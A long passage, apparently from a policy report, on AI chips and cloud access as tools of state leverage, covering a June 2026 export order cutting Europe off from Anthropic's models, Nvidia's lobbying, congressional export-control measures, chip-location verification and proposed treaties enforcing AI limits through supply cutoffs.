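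Anthropic's experience in June shows how little a promise to sue can protect customers. Anthropic publicly said the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours, because deliberately breaking export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A company can sue afterwards, but it has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. Microsoft might win such a case, but its customers would still be offline while the case was in court.

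The backup code and the separate European cloud are more useful, because European staff could keep existing systems running without American help. But American export rules can apply to American software abroad, so the US government could forbid the European partners to use the Swiss copy of the code. A European government would then have to decide whether to protect those partners. Without American security updates, the systems would also become easier to attack over time.

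Europeans worry at least as much about another American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American courts can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never be handed over this way, though he said it had not happened so far. This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, and a promise to keep the service running does not prevent it.

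### The substitutes

European governments and companies are trying to replace several different things, and some are much easier to replace than others.

| Substitute | Scale or cost | What it still needs from America |
|---|---|---|
| openDesk and other open-source office software | Schleswig-Holstein expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026, after spending €9 million on the change | Very little |
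| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | €7.8 billion of investment by 2040 | Ownership, software and chips |
| S3NS and Bleu, French-controlled clouds | Run by Thales, and by Orange and Capgemini | Google's and Microsoft's software, and chips |
| European providers' own clouds | About 15 per cent of the European market | Chips |
| AI gigafactories, planned by the EU | €20 billion for up to five sites | Chips |
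| Open-weight models | Free to download | Chips to run them |

Office software is the easiest to replace because open-source programs already do most of the same work. Cloud computing is harder to replace because customers have built their systems around one provider's databases and tools. S3NS and Bleu avoid that problem by offering Google's and Microsoft's software under French control. This arrangement protects customers better against American requests for data than against losing software updates.

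Nearly every large project depends on Nvidia. Jupiter in Germany, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Mistral, the leading French AI company, chose 18,000 Nvidia chips for the first phase of its own data centre. South Korea, another ally worried about dependence, agreed in October 2025 to obtain more than 260,000. Each EU gigafactory is supposed to have about 100,000 advanced chips. At an assumed $35,000 a chip, these would cost $3.5 billion, roughly three-quarters of the €4 billion available per site, so most of Europe's spending on independence would go to an American company.

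These projects still provide some insurance. Installed chips keep working after a ban, so a country that buys American chips and runs them at home would feel a cutoff gradually, through missed deliveries, rather than suddenly, through a closed cloud account.

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are the hardest to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of building them multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, so if a country took three years to match today's best model, a frontier model would by then cost 8 to 43 times as much to build. They also report that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than ten times the EU's gigafactory fund.

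European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute didn't think Europe could compete with models like Mythos, and wanted it to secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it needs.

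Open-weight models offer some protection against a cutoff, because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. The strongest ones now come from China. When British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network in July 2026, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. In a separate test of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed in about half of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 may be an adequate replacement for Fable in office work, but it was well behind Mythos in cyber defence.

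Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so the model needs at least ten Nvidia H200s with 141 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for users' requests. Two standard eight-chip servers would cost about $280,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. A bank or a ministry could afford that, but Chinese companies may stop publishing new versions, or their government could forbid them to. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese models to protect themselves from Washington are vulnerable to Beijing.

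The European Commission had unveiled a "tech sovereignty" package earlier in June, before the cut-off. It builds on an April 2025 plan that aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Virkkunen says that sovereignty does not mean protectionism, and Bertuzzi reports that EU governments are far from agreeing how much to spend. The Commission's own purchases have been small. In October 2025 it invited bids for up to €180 million of sovereign cloud services over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05 per cent of Europe's cloud spending in 2024.

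### Would Washington really cut off an ally?

Under the earlier model, a deliberate threat to cut off Europe's cloud services would be hard to believe. The United States gains little from denying Germany computing power, so D is small. C includes much of its largest companies' foreign revenue, and the EU could retaliate by restricting the ASML machines and servicing that American chipmakers need. Washington has backed away from smaller confrontations with the same allies, over the Siberian pipeline in 1982 and over ASML in 2024. The June order also ended quickly, partly because of what a longer ban might have cost the industry.

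This argument applies to long cut-offs that Washington imposes to win something from an ally. Short ones do the United States much less harm, and the June order shows that they can happen when nobody in Washington is thinking about Europe. Cloud buyers have to plan for both.

People who think one demonstration is enough can point to satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, merely because Washington might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. Most phones now use both systems, so the United States lost leverage but kept its users. Europe also knew how to build Galileo, but doesn't yet know how to build a model like Mythos.

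The effect of a single demonstration depends on the price of the alternative. If a European company lost €1 million for each day its AI system was down, an 18-day outage would cost it €18 million. An open-weight model kept in reserve that could do 70 per cent of the work would save €12.6 million of that.

| Company's estimate of the chance of an outage in a given year | Yearly value of the reserve |
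|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | €63,000 |
| 5 per cent | €630,000 |

Before June 2026 many companies would have chosen a figure near the first row, which would have made a reserve costing about €250,000 a year look wasteful. At 5 per cent the reserve easily pays for itself, but a private model costing several million euros a year does not. A brief cut-off therefore gives customers good reason to buy the reserve, while only governments may have reason to pay for a private model, because they also care about wars and about the leverage that the threat of a cut-off creates.

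The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects countries to turn away from American AI, probably towards Chinese alternatives, and CEPA thinks European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Sales figures don't show this yet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 61 per cent of the world market in the quarter after the order. But cloud contracts often last several years, and a customer can add a reserve supplier without leaving the main one, so most hedging wouldn't appear in one quarter's figures. After reports that Khan had lost his account, the International Criminal Court took about five months to choose new office software, which is among the easiest things to change.

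A contract of the kind Röttger recommends would still leave Europe exposed to an American export order, because the supplier must obey the order whatever it has signed. Only the American government can give Europe assurance against such orders. An agreed list of exempt allied organisations would have kept Europe's cyber defenders online in June, as the American list did for their American counterparts from 26 June, but the government that wrote the list could also change it.

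## November and December 2026: Nvidia, Congress and enforcement

Officials decide whether to impose, keep or trade away chip restrictions, and suppliers can lobby them. Nvidia did so with great success in 2025. By early December 2026, Congress was close to taking some of these decisions away from the president.

The earlier model treated the sender as a single decision-maker that compares D + P with C + R. A supplier can influence most of those terms from inside the sender's capital. It is the best source of information about its losses, C. It can lower D by arguing that the target's own chips are nearly as good, which makes denial look less valuable. It can lower P by helping a president present a reversal as a success. It also knows better than any regulator where its chips go, so the controls work badly without its help.

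If a restriction disappears days after Nvidia's chief executive visits the president, Beijing will expect Washington to drop the next threat too (a lower q), but it will also find a promise of relief easier to believe (a higher a). In the model, equal changes in q and a cancel out, so visible lobbying need not undermine a bargain. It does more harm to a policy of denial, which depends on everyone expecting the restriction to last.

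### Nvidia's lobbying in 2025

Nvidia had hardly any presence in Washington before 2025. That year Jensen Huang met President Trump privately at least six times, travelled abroad with him and helped pay for the new White House ballroom, according to Exame's *Como Huang convenceu Trump a liberar as vendas da Nvidia* (2025). Huang argued that American chips should be the world's standard.

Nvidia's influence on the H20 decision is hard to separate from China's, because Washington also wanted Chinese magnets. Nvidia's influence is clearer with the H200, because Trump approved its sale after the Busan truce and announced no Chinese concession in return. But David Sacks and other officials already wanted Chinese developers to use American chips, so Huang was partly telling the administration what it believed.

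Nvidia also defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill outstanding American orders before exporting advanced chips to China and similar destinations. The Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it inside the annual defence bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon, which buy the chips and wanted priority, supported the idea. Nvidia led the campaign against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill.

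Banks later said that Nvidia spent $5 million opposing the bill. His office claims that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted the bill's core principles, and the rule does cap Chinese sales and forbid delays to American orders. Nvidia therefore accepted much of the restriction, but as a rule that the Commerce Department could change without Congress's approval.

### Megaspeed and the return of Jensen Huang

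Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was one of Nvidia's major customers, is alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of the case. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The order of events does not prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, because the Justice Department handles criminal cases anyway. But Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of criticism.

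On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denied the allegation. Huang acknowledged the relationship on 8 November, and Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on 12 November that the FBI was investigating and that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Nobody has shown publicly that the relationship affected a chip sale or a government decision.

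Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang. The Standard's *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* reported that Trump publicly campaigned for his return and sent members of his administration to persuade the directors over the following weekend. On 22 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. It had asked the administration whether his return would endanger national security, and Trump said "we gave them the assurance", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*.

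That assurance is a problem for enforcement. Trump also declared that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, while the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, were still investigating Nvidia over matters that included alleged chip smuggling. Trump urged the company to keep reviewing its compliance with export controls, and the investigations can continue, but a prosecutor who finds evidence against Huang would now have to contradict the president.

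The episode also showed how hard it would be to punish Nvidia severely. The company lost roughly $1 trillion of market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its shares rose by about a third when he came back. A BIS denial order shut down most of ZTE's business in 24 days. It is hard to imagine any administration doing the same to Nvidia, and Nvidia's managers presumably know that.

However, Huang's return provoked people who could tighten the rules. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, promised strong export controls. California's attorney general, who doesn't work for the president, had already subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November over whether its chips or confidential information had reached China and what it had told investors. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office considered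 those questions still open after the reinstatement. Nvidia formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

### The Treasury and the Commerce Department

Much of the criticism fell on the Commerce Department, which both promotes and polices American exports. Lau and colleagues report that the department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build them into servers, and that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions. They had published no findings by early December.

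The Treasury, by contrast, had helped direct the November rule on rented computing. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, also negotiates with China, which makes his department's push for the stricter policy a little surprising. Neither department has publicly explained the division.

Beijing has to guess which department will decide. Suppose it thinks the Treasury would carry out a threat with probability 0.9 and Commerce with probability 0.3, and that each is equally likely to decide. Then q is 0.6. In the earlier table, a target facing a likely threat (q = 0.8) and reliable relief (a = 0.9) would concede. With q = 0.6, the benefit of conceding falls to 0.5 × 40 = 20, which equals what the target would give up, so it gains nothing by conceding.

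### The measures in the defence bill

Members of Congress often attach contested measures to the annual National Defense Authorization Act because it nearly always passes. In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have the chip provisions dropped or changed, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The White House helped remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025. This time it added wording on overseas data centres to one measure and gave technical advice on another without endorsing any of the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

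| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, and require notice to Congress before officials license weaker ones |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as the United States does, then extend American controls to their firms |

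The Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three, while the House's version had nothing comparable. By 3 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it that day, shortly before his committee questioned Huang, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text. Both chambers must still pass the bill. Trump must then sign it, or Congress must override his veto, as it did after he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.

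### Is the ban permanent?

Reports differ on whether the AI OVERWATCH Act bans the best chips permanently or for 18 months because versions of the measure differ. The bill that Banks introduced on 30 April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), orders BIS to refuse every licence for the most advanced chips and sets no end date. The version added to the Senate's defence bill in July lasts 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described the ban in an updated draft as permanent. Eastland's later account of the version that leaders approved gives "at least 18 months", the best description available until the text appears.

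An 18-month ban signed in December 2026 would expire in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office, so it would not bind the next president. A ban without an end date would bind the next president unless Congress repealed it, although the April bill lets BIS change the technical definitions two years after the Commerce Department sends Congress a required strategy report. BIS would first have to consult congressional committees and win a majority vote of an interagency committee.

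The April bill defines the most advanced chips as those with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of 21 or more. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 40,000, is well over the limit, while the H200 falls below both limits. Data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 face a stricter test and count as most advanced if they exceed roughly the limits of the October 2023 rule. Nvidia therefore couldn't repeat what it did with the H20 by designing a new chip for China with a TPP just under 21,000.

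The April bill treats the H200 as a weaker chip, but its restrictions would be much harsher than that suggests. It would cancel all existing licences for Chinese buyers and then stop BIS issuing new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department submits the strategy report. The bill sets no deadline for that report, so the secretary could keep sales frozen by delaying it. Afterwards BIS would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence and certify that the chips would not help China's military or reduce the supply to American customers. It is unclear whether the final version keeps the cancellation.

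Under the House's version, Congress could block a licence within those 30 days by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The procedure follows the one for large arms sales, which Congress has never used to stop a sale because the president can veto the resolution. The notice would probably matter more than the vote, because a buyer such as Tencent would have to be named before its chips shipped, not half a year later in leaked or published records.

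The April bill would let approved American cloud companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and passed annual checks. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered them a similar arrangement.

### Does a law make the restriction believable?

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act want to stop Trump or a successor from letting China buy the best chips as part of a trade deal. They have some reason to worry, because although Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, he suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version. If a ban became law, Chinese officials would gain nothing by asking for the chips, and Nvidia would gain less by lobbying the White House to allow sales.

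This is a stronger version of tying hands, since the president would need an act of Congress to back down, not just a willingness to take criticism. But such a ban isn't a threat, because China faces the same restriction whether or not it cooperates. That means q = 1 and a = 0, so q + a − 1 = 0 and the value of conceding is zero, however badly China needs the chips. The law would make denial more credible but end the use of those chips for coercion. Trump could not, for example, offer Blackwells for rare earths before the truce expires in January.

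That is a small loss if Washington never intended to sell them. It could still bargain with H200s, subject to the notice to Congress, and with the suspended affiliates rule. Nvidia and AMD object that broad restrictions will speed up China's own chipmaking. Their argument is weaker now that Beijing has kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s in Hong Kong to protect that industry.

A law also depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times until ByteDance agreed a deal a year later. Meanwhile, Apple and Google restored the app to their stores after the attorney general assured them they would not be punished. A chip ban would be harder to ignore, because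 to allow sales BIS would have to issue licences that the law expressly forbids. But a president who disliked the ban could still weaken it by investigating smugglers less.

The MATCH Act applies the same reasoning to allies. American officials would negotiate with them for a set period and then have to extend American controls to their companies. In 2024 Washington threatened ASML and Tokyo Electron with similar controls, then exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The act would make it harder for officials to back down, which makes the threat more credible but leaves them less flexibility if an ally refuses. ASML expects to earn about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue in China. Negotiators have already softened one provision, replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. This restores some of the discretion the act was supposed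 to remove.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 and fewer than 600 staff. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, an amount Nvidia earns in revenue in less than five hours. One BIS officer stationed abroad was responsible for checking exports across South-east Asia and Australia. The bureau must now handle licence applications from data centres with Chinese tenants, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would also require a report to Congress for each sale to China.

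Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 have wide ranges. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Most of the evidence comes from traders' advertisements, company records and court cases, which provide little information about undetected sales.

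The known cases are large enough to make the estimates plausible. In December 2025 prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At Nvidia's later asking price of $27,000 for an H200, that is about 6,000 chips. On the same day, Trump announced that H200s could be sold legally to China. Smuggling remained illegal, but it became harder for prosecutors to explain to a jury why the chips were dangerous.

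A company that breaks export law can face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, and people who do so deliberately risk prison. BIS has begun to impose penalties closer to the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over sales of about $1.1 billion to Huawei, or 27 per cent of their value. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, about twice the value of the equipment it had sent to SMIC through South Korea without licences.

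Even the maximum fine may not deter a smuggler if the authorities rarely catch anyone. Suppose a trader resells chips for 30 per cent more than he paid, and a fine would cost him twice what he paid. Smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 15 per cent. If the price in China rises to double what he paid, it is profitable up to a 50 per cent chance. A tighter ban that raises prices in China therefore makes a given fine less effective, and BIS would have to catch a larger share of smugglers to deter them as well as before. A shell company with no assets can ignore the fine, which leaves prison as the main deterrent for people American courts can reach, including through extradition.

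### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could give the inspectors some help. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

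maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Johor but not in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel through air about 50 per cent faster than light does through fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out China.

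A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. Inspectors can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. They also need landmarks close to the chips, especially near China's borders. Bangkok is about 800 kilometres from Yunnan province, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, even without the allowance for radio.

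The checks miss several things:

- A chip that is disconnected from the internet gives no answer. Its silence is a reason to inspect the site but gives no clue to where the chip went.
- If someone extracts the secret key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.
- The owner can move the chip after a check, so inspectors have to repeat it.
- The test locates the chip and not its user. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would pass every time.

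Smugglers would also have no reason to run the software on chips already in China. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless they pass regular checks, but customers would then own hardware that somebody else could switch off.

Nvidia long resisted compulsory tracking, and an industry group that it belongs to called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. The company evidently considers some tracking feasible, although a requirement in its own sales terms commits it to much less than a law would. Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing to sell a company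 more chips, which would seriously hurt a growing cloud company but do little to deter a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

Tracking could also reduce demand for American chips. Beijing was already suspicious of the H20, and a legal requirement to report a chip's location would give it a better reason to refuse the H200. European customers, who have fewer alternatives, would be asked to let American auditors see where their processors are, a few months after the June order shut them out of Anthropic's models.

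## Proposals to enforce AI agreements by cutting off chips and cloud access

Governments have so far restricted chips and cloud services for military, commercial and diplomatic reasons. Some researchers want them to use the same restrictions to make AI safer, by letting a country buy advanced chips only if it accepts limits on the AI it develops. This would be coercion rather than denial, because a country could get the restrictions lifted by complying.

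### Two proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of the NPT may not export nuclear material to most countries unless the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect it there. Under the proposal, a new International AI Agency would judge whether each country properly regulates its leading AI developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before the largest training runs. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the supply chain, would refuse large quantities of the newest chips to any country that failed. A country that later complied could ask them to reassess.

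Under Belfield's proposal, the suppliers would withhold chips only in the last phase. They would first register every advanced chip, which he thinks needs reports from as few as six companies, then audit the register and add security features to the chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, under the leadership of the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and restrict research into more capable AI. They would also have to put any group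 of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site open to inspectors. This threshold is about one forty-seventh of the 12 million TPP limit in the American rule of November 2026 on renting to Chinese companies.

Members would by default refuse to supply AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any country that stayed outside the treaty. They would need authorisation to sell it even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes. The country could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues mention bans on cloud rental and on access to AI models only as further steps members could take.

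Joining the coalition would restore a country's supply. A member that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, an order to give up hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, but would have to stop once the coalition confirmed that the dangerous work had ended. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after removing or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

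### What the threats need

These proposals require the supplier countries to stay united. Belfield thinks they would, because all five are allies and none would want a "compute haven" with lax rules to undercut its own industry. He also notes that many stages of AI chip production have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is an advantage over CoCom, whose members lost sales to each other's firms.

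The draft treaty would place heavier demands on the suppliers by requiring both the United States and China to consent to any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even within one member country. Beijing could therefore block Applied Materials from selling a machine to Intel, or ASML from selling one to TSMC. Washington has spent years trying to gain that kind of control over China's factories and would be very reluctant to give Beijing the same control over American ones.

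Enforcing an agreement also requires counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers may become able to spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Checks built into the chips would require fewer visits, but Ansari finds that the tools most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

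Existing chips are the larger difficulty. The table shows what Scher and colleagues say about finding clusters and how long each cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit. The times are based on their assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

| H100s in one place | Ease of finding them | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
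| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years |

An unregistered cluster of a few hundred chips could break the limit within weeks. Inspectors in China would start with only a rough idea of how many chips smugglers had already brought in. One illegal training run would not be a disaster, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. But it would show the other members that cheating was possible, and each might then suspect the rest.

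The third condition is that the target can't replace its supply before its existing chips wear out or become useless. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That argument works for his agreement, under which compliant countries keep racing ahead, but much less well for a freeze. If everyone else has stopped at 10²⁴ operations, an outsider with old H100s isn't falling behind, and its stock is a threat for as long as the chips run.

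Better algorithms would make small stocks of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could do what 432 do now. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research as well as chips, although limits on research are harder to enforce.

Countries that comply must also believe they will get their chips. A treaty would help by giving suppliers more to lose if they break their promises. An agency that certified countries by published criteria would also look more reliable than a Commerce Department that banned the H20 and allowed it again within months. But the draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body that approves chip transfers, and lets them amend the text together without the other members' consent.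 A country such as Brazil would have to trust both governments, and would lose its large clusters if it changed its mind.

### When the target is the main supplier

The United States is the hardest country to restrain under either proposal, because its companies lead in AI and design most of the chips. On paper, Belfield's rule would bind it too, since Taiwan would have to stop shipping American-designed chips to American buyers if the agency refused to certify the United States. A refusal is plausible, because the presidential order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had also required American developers to report their largest training runs. The United States would now be demanding regulation abroad that it had partly abandoned at home.

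Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council that decides by consensus. Either could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other could still act alone, because the treaty lets members attack dangerous projects and has the council review the attack afterwards. But Chinese sabotage of American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Beijing would risk that only if it feared American AI more than war, and the threat would deter Washington only if Washington believed that it did.

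Other suppliers have the physical means to slow the United States down. Whether they could credibly threaten to do so is another matter.

- Taiwan has the tightest hold, because TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. But TSMC earns most of its revenue from high-performance computing, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.
- South Korea's two memory makers supply most high-bandwidth memory. By the earlier formula, losing them would raise a buyer's effective cost about sixfold. American troops help to defend the country, which makes such a threat nearly as hard to believe as Taiwan's.
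- The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines and engineers. This would hurt slowly, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego.
- China doesn't need American protection and loses little by withholding minerals. It is also the only one of the four that has made Washington back down, in 2025.

China's success is weak evidence that it could enforce limits on AI. For the United States, giving up the lead in AI would be a far larger concession (a much higher G) than withdrawing trade restrictions, some only weeks old, and it could endure the shortage while it built new mines and refineries. The three allies might have more influence if they acted together, because Washington would find it harder to punish all three, but they would do so only if they feared American AI more than the loss of American protection.

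Even if foreign suppliers cut off all supply, the United States would still have the chips it already has, and a single site like xAI's in Memphis could exceed the treaty's limit within hours. They could therefore slow the growth of American AI but could not enforce a freeze.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures for governments worried that a member might leave an agreement. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. New chips could also require regular approval from several governments to keep running. Such controls would work as fast as closing a cloud account, and they would cover existing chips fitted with the switches. But they would give a rival power over much of a country's economy, which it might use in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested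 dividing this power among several governments but have not worked out the details.

The American government is better placed than any foreign supplier to restrain American companies. Belfield proposes letting a company build up large numbers of chips only if it submits to government oversight. Washington's June order to Anthropic showed that it can act, but it would have to want these limits, and no foreign government can make it want them.

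### Would the threat create rival suppliers?

Belfield accepts that his agreement, under which countries must pass a test to buy chips, would encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and ways of training AI with less computing power. He also expects complaints that it divides the world unfairly, as critics say the NPT does, and resentment from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

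He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling has been relatively small, and that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away" despite heavy investment. The first reply is true of China but not of Saudi Arabia or India, which can still buy American chips and would face a new threat. Estimates of smuggling have grown since he wrote in 2024. His view of self-sufficiency has held up better. Chinese chips have taken over most of their home market, but Huawei still can't fill its orders.

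Belfield's best reply is that his agreement, unlike the present controls, would let China regain access by regulating its AI developers, which would give it less reason to pay for an inferior domestic industry. But he expects the certifying agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. Beijing would have to let its rivals judge its AI industry and then trust them to sell to it, so it would probably keep funding Huawei.

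Scher and colleagues would try to stop rival suppliers from appearing. Members could buy chips fairly freely, which gives countries a reason to join, but the council could cap chip production and refuse chipmaking equipment to a member that might build up an industry and then leave. An outsider that started a dangerous project would face sanctions and possibly attack. This might work against a country with no chip industry, but China's industry is already too large for it to work there. The treaty therefore needs China as a founder, and its threats would fall mostly on smaller countries. Ansari adds that all such plans depend on chipmaking being concentrated in a few places, which may not last much longer than it takes to develop the new verification tools.

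### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about the risks of AI, alongside deals on trade and investment. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the governments said in September they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI in November. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the channel to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House.

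Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI.

These commitments resemble the first stages of Scher and colleagues' proposed path to a treaty, which begins with joint declarations and secure lines between officials. The announced results did not include the later stages, which limit training and share records of where chips are. The two leaders also wanted different things. Xi said that AI must stay "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and that his country was "not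 going to be putting on brakes". Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty.

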